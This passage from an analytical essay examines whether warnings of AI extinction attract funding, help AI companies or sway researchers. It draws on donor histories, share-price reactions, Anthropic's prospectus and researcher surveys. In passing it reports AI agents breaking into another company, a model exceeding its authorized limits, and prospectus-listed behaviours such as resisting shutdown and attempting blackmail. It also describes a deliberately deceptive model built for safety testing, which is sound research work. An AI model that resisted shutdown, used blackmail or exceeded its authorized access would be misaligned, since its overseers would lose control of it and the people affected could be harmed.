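Singularity University is a clearer case of a promise attracting funding. Google and several entrepreneurs helped fund it, its teachers used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. But the money paid for nine-week and ten-day courses rather than AI research. The courses covered ten fields, including energy, space and law. Geraci doesn't say how much Google gave or why. The company may have believed in the Singularity or wanted contact with the executives and founders who took the courses.

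The university's location at NASA's Ames Research Park is weaker evidence than Google's money. It shows that NASA was willing to host the university, which gave the university some prestige, but not that NASA expected a Singularity or spent any of its research budget on one.

### Should researchers keep quiet to protect their budgets?

Some people have the opposite worry, that warnings about AI will scare away funding. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual "Luddite" award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse. In late 2015 its president, Robert Atkinson, complained of "Luddite-induced paranoia" in a report, and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark replied angrily.

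In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) attributed to ITIF the view that research on long-term AI safety is unnecessary and could reduce funding for AI. They answered that such research might take decades, so it made sense to start before anyone needed the results. They also accused Atkinson of implying that researchers should hide possible risks to humanity if mentioning them might cost money. They pointed out that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that their fields had flourished.

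Russell and Tegmark are right that a threat to budgets is no reason to conceal a danger. However, their argument doesn't justify exaggerating the danger, and a researcher can report it without sounding paranoid. The comparison with weapons bans is also limited. Biologists could give up germ warfare and continue nearly all their other work, but if the danger lies in highly capable AI itself, preventing it might mean restricting the field's main line of research.

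ITIF's fear about funding looks mistaken so far. Russell and Tegmark replied that AI had received more investment than ever while the debate over its dangers grew, including a billion-dollar commitment to the newly founded OpenAI. Longer-term figures cited by Thais support them. Private investment in AI was around $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times higher than in 2013, which implies about $5.2 billion in 2013 and average growth of 38% a year. Investment could have dipped briefly in between, and public research grants may have followed a different path, but the warnings of 2014 and 2015 clearly didn't start a winter in private funding. Work mentions that the editor of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* had cautioned in 2008 that an AI winter might come in the 2010s.

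Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but the sociology of expectations suggests why they did so little damage. AI winters are supposed to begin when a technology does less than its promoters claimed. Someone who warns that AI will become too powerful is also predicting that it will work, which gives investors no reason to expect disappointment and may even encourage them. Warnings could still reduce funding by leading to strict laws. Russell and Tegmark thought accidents were the greater danger, and gave the example of the stock market's "Flash Crash", the kind of failure that could damage public confidence in AI.

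### What the warnings raised for safety research

Warnings about AI have also attracted money for research on keeping it under control. The entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the launch of the Singularity Institute in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Peter Thiel became a prominent donor later, after Yudkowsky had changed his mind and begun warning about the dangers. Yudkowsky sounded sure of himself in both periods, so his confidence may have appealed to donors, but so may his ideas or his personal contacts with them, and a few wealthy people are too small a sample to show which mattered.

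In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and Leverhulme, a British research charity, followed with $15 million. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the year before. He had also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which makes a grave argument in restrained prose. If the book helped to persuade him, its calm style did not prevent it from doing so. But he also knew many people in the field and had his own views about technology, and we can't tell from the timing of the gift how much each of these influenced him.

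The two gifts add up to $25 million, a fortieth of the sum that OpenAI's backers, Musk among them, announced that December. It isn't obvious whether OpenAI's billion dollars should count as funding for AI safety or for AI development. Russell and Tegmark describe it as an investment in "beneficial AI research" and also count it as part of the growth in AI funding. If OpenAI counts as a safety project, fear of AI raised over a billion dollars for safety in one year. Otherwise, some of the largest sums raised by that fear went towards building the technology.

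The same problem affects grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence how OpenAI handled safety.

Open Philanthropy provides the best evidence for the view that argument matters more than tone, because its staff explained many of their decisions in public. Holden Karnofsky, who later led it, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, complaining in part that its staff seemed to overestimate their own rationality. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. That year the foundation gave the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $500,000, while stating strong reservations about its research. The institute's self-assurance had apparently counted against it, and years of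 discussion had partly overcome that. But published reasons can leave out what first caught a donor's attention, which may have been an alarming essay.

A foundation could test how tone affects its own reviewers. It could write a calm and an urgent introduction for each of several real proposals, then randomly decide which version each reviewer sees. The methods, budget and stated probability of disaster would have to be the same in both. If the urgent versions got higher scores, tone would be influencing grants, at least among professional reviewers. Wealthy donors who give money after reading a book might respond differently.

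Governments started later, with larger sums. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (then about $125 million) for a taskforce on the models behind systems like ChatGPT. The open letter calling for a pause had appeared a month earlier, but the extinction statement came a month later, so it can't have prompted the funding. The announcement also stressed Britain's competitiveness and the wide use of AI. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. That spring's warnings could more plausibly have influenced this change of purpose than the original sum, but ministers had also watched ChatGPT spread and heard from the companies' leaders in person.

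Private investors put roughly 750 times as much into AI in 2022 as the British government initially set aside for its taskforce. This ratio exaggerates the gap between AI investment and safety spending because it compares worldwide investment with one country's initial budget. A fairer total for safety would include spending by other governments, foundations and the safety teams inside AI companies, whose budgets are rarely public. Even if that total were twenty times the taskforce's budget, investors would still have put more than thirty-five dollars into AI for every dollar spent on safety.

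Officials have since changed their vocabulary. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and in June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were founded during a period of alarm about AI and kept testing AI models after their governments stopped using the language of alarm.

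## Whether warnings of extinction help AI companies

In the 2010s, some of the money donated out of fear of AI went to a company that builds it. Critics think warnings of extinction usually benefit AI companies. In their view, executives who say their products could kill everyone are also advertising how powerful those products are. These critics say the warnings attract investors, give the executives a leading part in policy, and draw regulators' attention away from the harms AI already causes.

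### The sales pitch

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied a month later that a warning can be both "alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. AI companies have yet to prove that they can earn back the enormous sums they spend, so they have to persuade people that they own the most powerful technology in history. Warnings of extinction help, Serazio suggests, because people who believe that a machine could wipe out civilization will also believe that it can handle their work emails.

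The argument behind the joke has a gap, because something can be dangerous without being useful, like a virus that kills millions of people. But warnings about AI usually describe great intelligence, which would be useful as well as dangerous. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times to explain the threat. The phrase would work well in an advertisement, and Quartz thought the essay also read as "a positioning statement".

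Serazio's study of more than seventy television commercials for AI suggests that companies talk to customers differently. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* describes one exception, a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several imagined ways. The commercial is a joke that viewers can enjoy without believing that AI is dangerous.

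The same article quotes *The AI Con*, a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of the industry. They accept that some people who signed public statements about AI risk are sincere, but write that for others the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". They accuse Musk and Altman of seeking investment in their companies, and others of seeking money for their research centres. Adam Becker, writing in *The Atlantic*, argues that even sincere warnings of doom serve the companies' interests, and counts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among them. That book is hard to fit into his argument, because the companies would have to give up their most ambitious work if governments adopted its proposals.

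Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that executives' talk of extinction, whether or not they believe it, is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. AI executives instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet. Kayser-Bril sees this difference as the sign of a new strategy,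 but executives who believe what they say would also be expected to give such warnings.

He thinks the strategy worked in Brussels. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months afterwards she pushed to weaken much of the Act. The timing fits his account, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons, such as wanting European AI companies to compete. Drafts or minutes would be much better evidence if they showed that officials dropped a rule on discrimination because they had begun to worry about extinction.

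In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add two items to the critics' list of ways extinction warnings may help AI companies. The warnings can attract recruits who like to work on something that sounds important, and they can encourage burdensome safety rules that protect large companies from small competitors. The researchers also warn that academics with no stake in the industry may promote its interests by accident. Much of the support they cite is commentary, so the list is more useful for deciding what to look for than for proving that the benefits exist.

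### Four alleged effects

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* restates these complaints as an argument with two premises. The first is that warnings of extinction have four effects, and the second is that anything with those effects distracts people from present harms. The seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper ask three questions about each effect.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Do the warnings cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
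|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money can go to present and future problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates while playing risks down | Self-regulation could, but the warnings also strengthen the case for regulation |
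| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence. In 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting risks to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | No. He vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

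One of the analysis's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. The analysis shows that the critics have asserted more than they have demonstrated, but it makes a weaker case that they are wrong. ChatGPT probably explains most of the rise in investment, but other causes may have contributed, and a lack of evidence for them means little if nobody has looked for any.

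The comparison with tobacco shows that executives can dominate a policy debate without predicting catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether predicting catastrophe helps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. That September, he and other AI executives met President Trump at the White House. He might have been invited because of his warnings, but the head of a company as large as Anthropic would probably have been invited anyway.

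The evidence about politicians consists mainly of two American examples, California's laws and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the claim that warnings of extinction make politicians in general forget present harms, but they aren't evidence of what happened in Brussels.

The premise about distraction is the weaker of the two. Attention isn't a fixed quantity, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read about extinction stayed worried about present harms. The philosophers concede that we sometimes have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data helps people the model would otherwise treat unfairly, but it may do nothing to keep a more capable model under control.

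The sales argument could be true even if the distraction argument is false. A warning might help a company raise billions without drawing any inspectors away from discrimination cases. Finding out whether warnings help companies raise money requires looking at investors.

### Do investors pay for danger?

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk agreed with him. The following Monday, AI shares fell around the world. An index of chip companies dropped 6%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). The broader Nasdaq index fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks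 slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

This counts against the idea that warnings of danger help sell shares, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. Investors were also reacting to a proposed slowdown, which would reduce orders for chips even if AI were harmless. Altman had also ruled out listing OpenAI that year, and borrowing costs were at their highest for years. Anthropic itself had no public share price.

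A better test would be to collect many warnings by AI executives and compare how AI shares moved after each one with the moves expected from the rest of the market. The test would have to separate warnings in which executives ask for a slowdown from those in which they only describe a danger. If prices tended to rise after the second kind, the critics would be right about investment.

Anthropic's prospectus, made public that autumn, is also informative because the company wrote it for investors and could be sued over false statements in it. The 335-page document lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its risk section takes up 28% of the pages. The share is about 15% for Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, based on page counts in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors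 include blowback from runaway AI*. However, long lists of risks are common in such filings, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. They protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned.

After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays the danger down and tries to sound as normal as possible. The State of AI had pointed out in September that talk of extinction was an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its rivals until directors had to sign their names to it. If executives believed that such talk attracted shareholders, they would have had less reason to tone it down. However, investors had heard stronger warnings a few weeks earlier. The company's core business plan, as thezvi reads it, is to have AI improve itself, but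 the company also warns in the risk section that this could outpace its safeguards.

It also treats public fear as a business risk. Boston 25 News quotes a passage warning that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on *Politico*, says Anthropic also lists its own public positions on safety as a risk, because it fears they could lead to investigations, lost government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that SpaceX warned of backlash in its prospectus too. But when strategists from the bank Morgan Stanley met American investors, the main worries about public hostility concerned lost jobs and electricity bills, so extinction may matter less to shareholders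 than either side of this argument assumes.

The warnings didn't prevent Anthropic's share sale from succeeding. The company sold shares at $83 each in November, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed 17% higher on their first day, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows. Investors had an ordinary reason to buy, because the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

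Whether a warning raises a company's value may depend on what investors already believe. Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion if its AI proves powerful and nothing otherwise, and that strict regulation would halve that value. A warning makes investors more confident that the AI will be powerful, but also raises the chance of strict regulation from 10% to 25%.

| Investors' confidence in the AI | Value before the warning | Value after the warning |
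|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 60% | $475 billion | $525 billion |
| Rises from 90% to 92% | $855 billion | $805 billion |

These invented numbers show how warnings could help a young company, as the critics claim, without helping an established one. Once nearly everyone believes that AI is powerful, warnings do little to advertise it, but they could still lead to regulation.

### Companies founded on concern

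Fear of AI probably helped the companies most at the beginning. Musk was already warning about AI when he and others backed the founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. People who expect somebody to build a dangerous machine may decide to fund a laboratory so that careful people build it first.

Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly. All seven had worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021, and they told journalists they wanted it to put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their view that nobody can lead on safety through theory alone, without building advanced models. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Hubinger plan a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, so that his colleagues could test whether ordinary training would remove the deception. He was still at Anthropic three years later, when he publicly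 supported Coxon's warning.

This is better evidence for the critics than the share prices are. Concern about extinction gave Anthropic a purpose that set it apart from OpenAI, and it attracted at least some researchers who might have refused to work for an ordinary technology company. But this account comes largely from the founders, who have reason to make their motives look noble, and high pay would have attracted many of the same people. Recruiting this way also fits poorly with Bender and Hanna's description of a con, because a company that recruits people through their fear of AI ends up with employees who believe the warnings.

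Fiction can have the same effect. In a 1960s short story by Arthur C. Clarke, a telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Religion News Service notes that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credited the story with inspiring him.

### What the speakers gave up

A warning is less likely to be marketing if the speaker gives up something a salesman would keep. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticize the industry freely, and Coxon left Anthropic ten weeks before its shares went on sale. Companies have made sacrifices too, but most of these also have a commercial explanation.

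| Action | What it cost | What a purely self-interested company might have been thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agrees to let outside monitors check its work | Some secrecy and control | Monitors reassure customers and regulators |
| Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown | A fall in AI shares before his own company's listing | New rules would hold back smaller rivals |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | A delay to new models | Its agents had just broken into another company |
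| OpenAI shelves a model that exceeded its authorized limits | Lost sales | The model could have led to lawsuits |
| OpenAI puts off its share sale | Later access to money | Investors were nervous |
| Anthropic refuses some military uses of its models | The Pentagon labels it a supply-chain risk | The refusal appeals to staff and customers |

OpenAI's pause and its shelved release are good evidence that the company takes failures of control seriously, but weak evidence that anyone there expects extinction. Companies also act this way over lesser dangers, as when a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. OpenAI had resumed training by mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

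Amodei's essay is harder to interpret. He committed Anthropic to outside monitors without waiting for anyone else, but he made the slowdown depend on other companies and governments, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. This condition doesn't reveal much about Amodei's motives. It lets a company promise a slowdown while giving up little until its rivals make the same promise, but somebody who sincerely feared AI might also attach it, because a careful company that stops by itself gives the lead to a less careful one.

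The financial analyst Gil Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and use it to prevent competition. The two companies may well have an incentive to do so, but their opponents have incentives too. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, dismissed doomsday scenarios as unfounded, and a slowdown in AI development would have cut his company's chip sales.

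Anthropic kept expanding throughout. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, so a share sale was already in preparation when Amodei published his September essay. The Tech Portal reported that, by the time of the listing, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026).

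These commitments make Amodei's call for a slowdown both more and less credible. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, so a real slowdown would hurt it badly, and proposing one would have been risky for a cynical executive. But the commitments also give the company a powerful reason not to follow through. The harm might be smaller than it looks, since the analyst Joel Brookhart told the Los Angeles Times that a pause wouldn't slow growth much, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

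The founders have also kept more control than their early statements suggested. In 2023 *Vox* called it remarkable that they were handing control of the board to outside experts. At the listing, a trust elected four of the seven directors, but the founders together held 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can overrule the trust.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes his pledge not to yield to business or political pressure. He stated no exception for what rivals do, so outsiders can test the promise. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for months while a competitor sells a similar one, and no incident or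 regulator has forced the delay, it will be hard to call the warnings mere marketing.

### Motive, effect and truth

The motive behind a warning about AI, its effect on AI companies and its truth are separate questions. A company that sells smoke alarms, for example, profits when people fear fires. Its advertisements may increase sales whether its owner started it after losing a house or only wants the money, and houses burn down either way. Much of the quarrel over AI warnings comes from people answering a claim of one kind with a claim of another. Coxon's denial that his warning was a stunt was about his motive and Serazio's reply was about its effect, so neither bears on whether AI will kill anyone.

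A speaker's motive matters when the listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Kurzweil's wish to live forever, Amodei's shares and Huang's chip sales are reasons to discount their opinions, but not evidence that outsiders can check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* notes that several behaviours in Anthropic's prospectus, such as resisting shutdown and attempting blackmail, match previously reported incidents.

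In a letter to Guterres and other leaders, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones tried to avoid the question of motive. He wrote that opinions ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype", and that "Either way, governments must now step in." He may be right, but what governments should do depends on which view is correct. They may need the treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants if the danger is real. If it is hype, financial regulators should ask what companies have told their investors, and governments that signed a treaty would be endorsing the companies' marketing.

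## How AI researchers have responded to the rhetoric

Governments deciding whether to take warnings of extinction seriously will probably ask AI researchers. Leading researchers dismissed such warnings in 2009, and many now take them seriously. But how worried they seem depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, set up a panel on AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Thomas Dietterich. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

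An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI was partly a response to urgent writing on the subject. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), mentions that some members thought non-experts had come to feel a sense of urgency, and gives Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples. One of the panel's three groups examined popular hopes and fears about AI, and thought that futurists and the public dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked AI's ordinary uses.

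The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The group on popular fears advised researchers to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable.

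The interim report doesn't provide that explanation. It contains no probabilities and no reply to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman note that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a good reason to think advanced AI was far off, but not to think it would be safe.

The tone of the warnings seems to have contributed to the panel's scepticism. Selman recalls in his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings came from outside AI and that the panel found them "too alarmist".

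### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was harder to dismiss as an outsider or an opponent, because he was trying to build AGI and shared many of the Singularity Institute's hopes. In 2008 he took the title of director of research at the institute, which also helped to fund his OpenCog project that year. Two years later he published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race.

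Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had found no clear argument for the claim. He therefore assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift away from them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
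- Unless its designers have proved it friendly, such a rise will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. He argued that human values are fairly robust because they have changed over time and already take many forms. He thought a very fast rise was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He saw no way to estimate how such a rise would end until researchers had experimented with early AGIs.

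His main complaint was that the institute had shown only that something frightening was possible, not likely. To use invented numbers, if a very fast rise has a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk from this route is 25%, which is alarming but far from "highly likely". For the risk to be 90%, each chance would have to be about 95% if the two were equal.

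Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe, because physicists might revise the laws the proof relied on and nobody knew how to define friendliness mathematically. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, studying their ethics and abilities, and then deciding whether to go further or pause.

Goertzel wrote the essay, a detailed attack on his commenters' position, because hostile comments had swamped his blog. One commenter told him that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". The comments didn't persuade him to stop, and he answered with rhetoric of his own, writing that anyone who held back beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was killing his grandmother.

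Goertzel returned to the missing argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute. He recalls a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon, from the institute, told students that a superhuman AGI built without a careful theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, since developers would choose a roughly human-like design and bring it up among people. By his account, she then fell back on saying that the risk was at least not zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

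Moving from "almost sure" to "not zero" changes the claim, and Goertzel called this shift intellectually dishonest. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser largely conceded, saying that the idea was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

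A reader commented that the argument was simple: a very fast rise would make an AI immensely powerful, its goals would then become fixed, and the results would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value. This mostly restates the premises that Goertzel doubted. Goertzel's own position had a similar weakness. He thought a very intelligent machine would be unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, because he felt such a goal was out of harmony with the cosmos. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

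Goertzel objected to the certainty with which the institute's supporters spoke, not to calling AGI an existential risk. Muehlhauser's answer suggests that they were more certain than the published reasoning justified. Bostrom gave a much fuller argument two years later in *Superintelligence*.

### Objections to the claim, the tone and the speaker

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, lists 35 objections to warnings about AI and sorts them into six classes.

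| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far away to matter now |
| Technical | 13 | People can always turn the machine off |
| AI safety | 5 | Safety research is impossible until superintelligence exists |
| Ethical | 4 | Smarter beings deserve to replace us |
| Biased | 6 | AI safety researchers don't write code |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent any problems |

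Almost all of these objections are about content. Only two clearly concern tone or publicity, and Yampolskiy puts both in the "biased" class. One is a dislike of sensational coverage, which he thinks leads researchers to associate any talk of AI risk with *The Terminator*. The other is the advice to keep quiet because public discussion could cost the field its funding. The complaint that safety researchers don't write code is about their qualifications, and Yampolskiy replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

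Tone is much more prominent in the insults Yampolskiy quotes, which include "doom-and-gloom", "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Researchers may dislike a warning's tone and then give technical reasons for rejecting the warning. Yampolskiy's list can't show how often this happens, because he catalogued kinds of objection and didn't count the people who make them.

He is also a partisan in the dispute. He compares the critics to people who deny climate change, and uses the AAAI panel's scepticism as an example. His replies vary in quality. He answers Goertzel's objection to Salamon, that developers don't pick minds at random, by arguing that competition between products doesn't guarantee good ones, and he points to the poor quality of most software. This is a fair reason to doubt that developers will get an AI's goals exactly right, but it doesn't show that getting them slightly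 wrong would be fatal.

One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that most AI researchers aren't worried. He calls this irrelevant, because voting doesn't decide what is true. But people who can't judge the technical arguments themselves have good reason to care what researchers think. He also says the claim is false, which surveys can help to check.

### Two questions, two impressions

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. Karanam sorted their answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" by hand and reports them in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* AI Impacts instead asks researchers how likely they think future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares give the wording and results from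 2023, and Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Type of question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | Open: the biggest worry | 3,718 answers | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Direct: a probability | 1,321 answers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
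| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Direct: a probability | 1,580 respondents in the whole survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

UCL's 3.4% is a share of researchers, while AI Impacts' 10% is a probability, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried most about fake news, UCL would report that none of them named existential risk, and AI Impacts would report a median of 10%.

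The questions also lead people to think differently. An open question makes researchers choose one or two worries, and they may prefer harms they have already seen. They also have to think of extinction unprompted, which few British adults did when Rethink Priorities asked them about threats to humanity. With a direct question, researchers have to consider extinction and give a number. Someone who had never thought about it may write 5% or 10% because zero seems overconfident. The open question is therefore better for learning what researchers usually worry about, and the direct question is better for learning whether they dismiss extinction when they consider it.

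Karanam's title also says the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. Her evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that few name it as their biggest worry. She also counts related fears separately, with alignment and control receiving 4.0% of mentions, advanced AI 2.0% and disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these total 10.4%, but the share of researchers who raised any of these concerns is probably lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) were each about as common as all four combined.

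More of the researchers worried about hype (5.1%) than about existential risk. The hype category covers exaggerated promises as well as warnings. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, as if they lived in a science-fiction film. Another 5.4% worried that the public misunderstands AI.

### Criticism of AI Impacts

Dietterich, who had sat on the AAAI panel, declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American*, for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of them took a "doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion.

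This is a reasonable objection to those questions, but the extinction question in the table refers only to "future AI advances". Earlier questions could still have influenced the answers. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Researchers' forecasts in these surveys depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 edition, gives 2047 as the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although they should be fairly close because an occupation is made up of tasks. In the 2024 edition the gap was still 56 years.

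Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which take existential risk seriously. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. She also argued that there should be at least one survey on whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Sceptics can test the effect of the wording by giving AI Impacts' question and a neutral alternative to random halves of the same sample. Karanam also has a point of view, as her references to "doomers" and "media hype" show, and she did most of the sorting herself.

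Non-response could matter more. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%. If the other 90% would have given an average probability of 5%, the average for everyone would be about 6% instead of 18%. The assumption most favorable to AI Impacts is that people who didn't reply think like those who did. Grace's team partly tested this assumption in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, but the people who replied could still have been more or less worried than those who didn't. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

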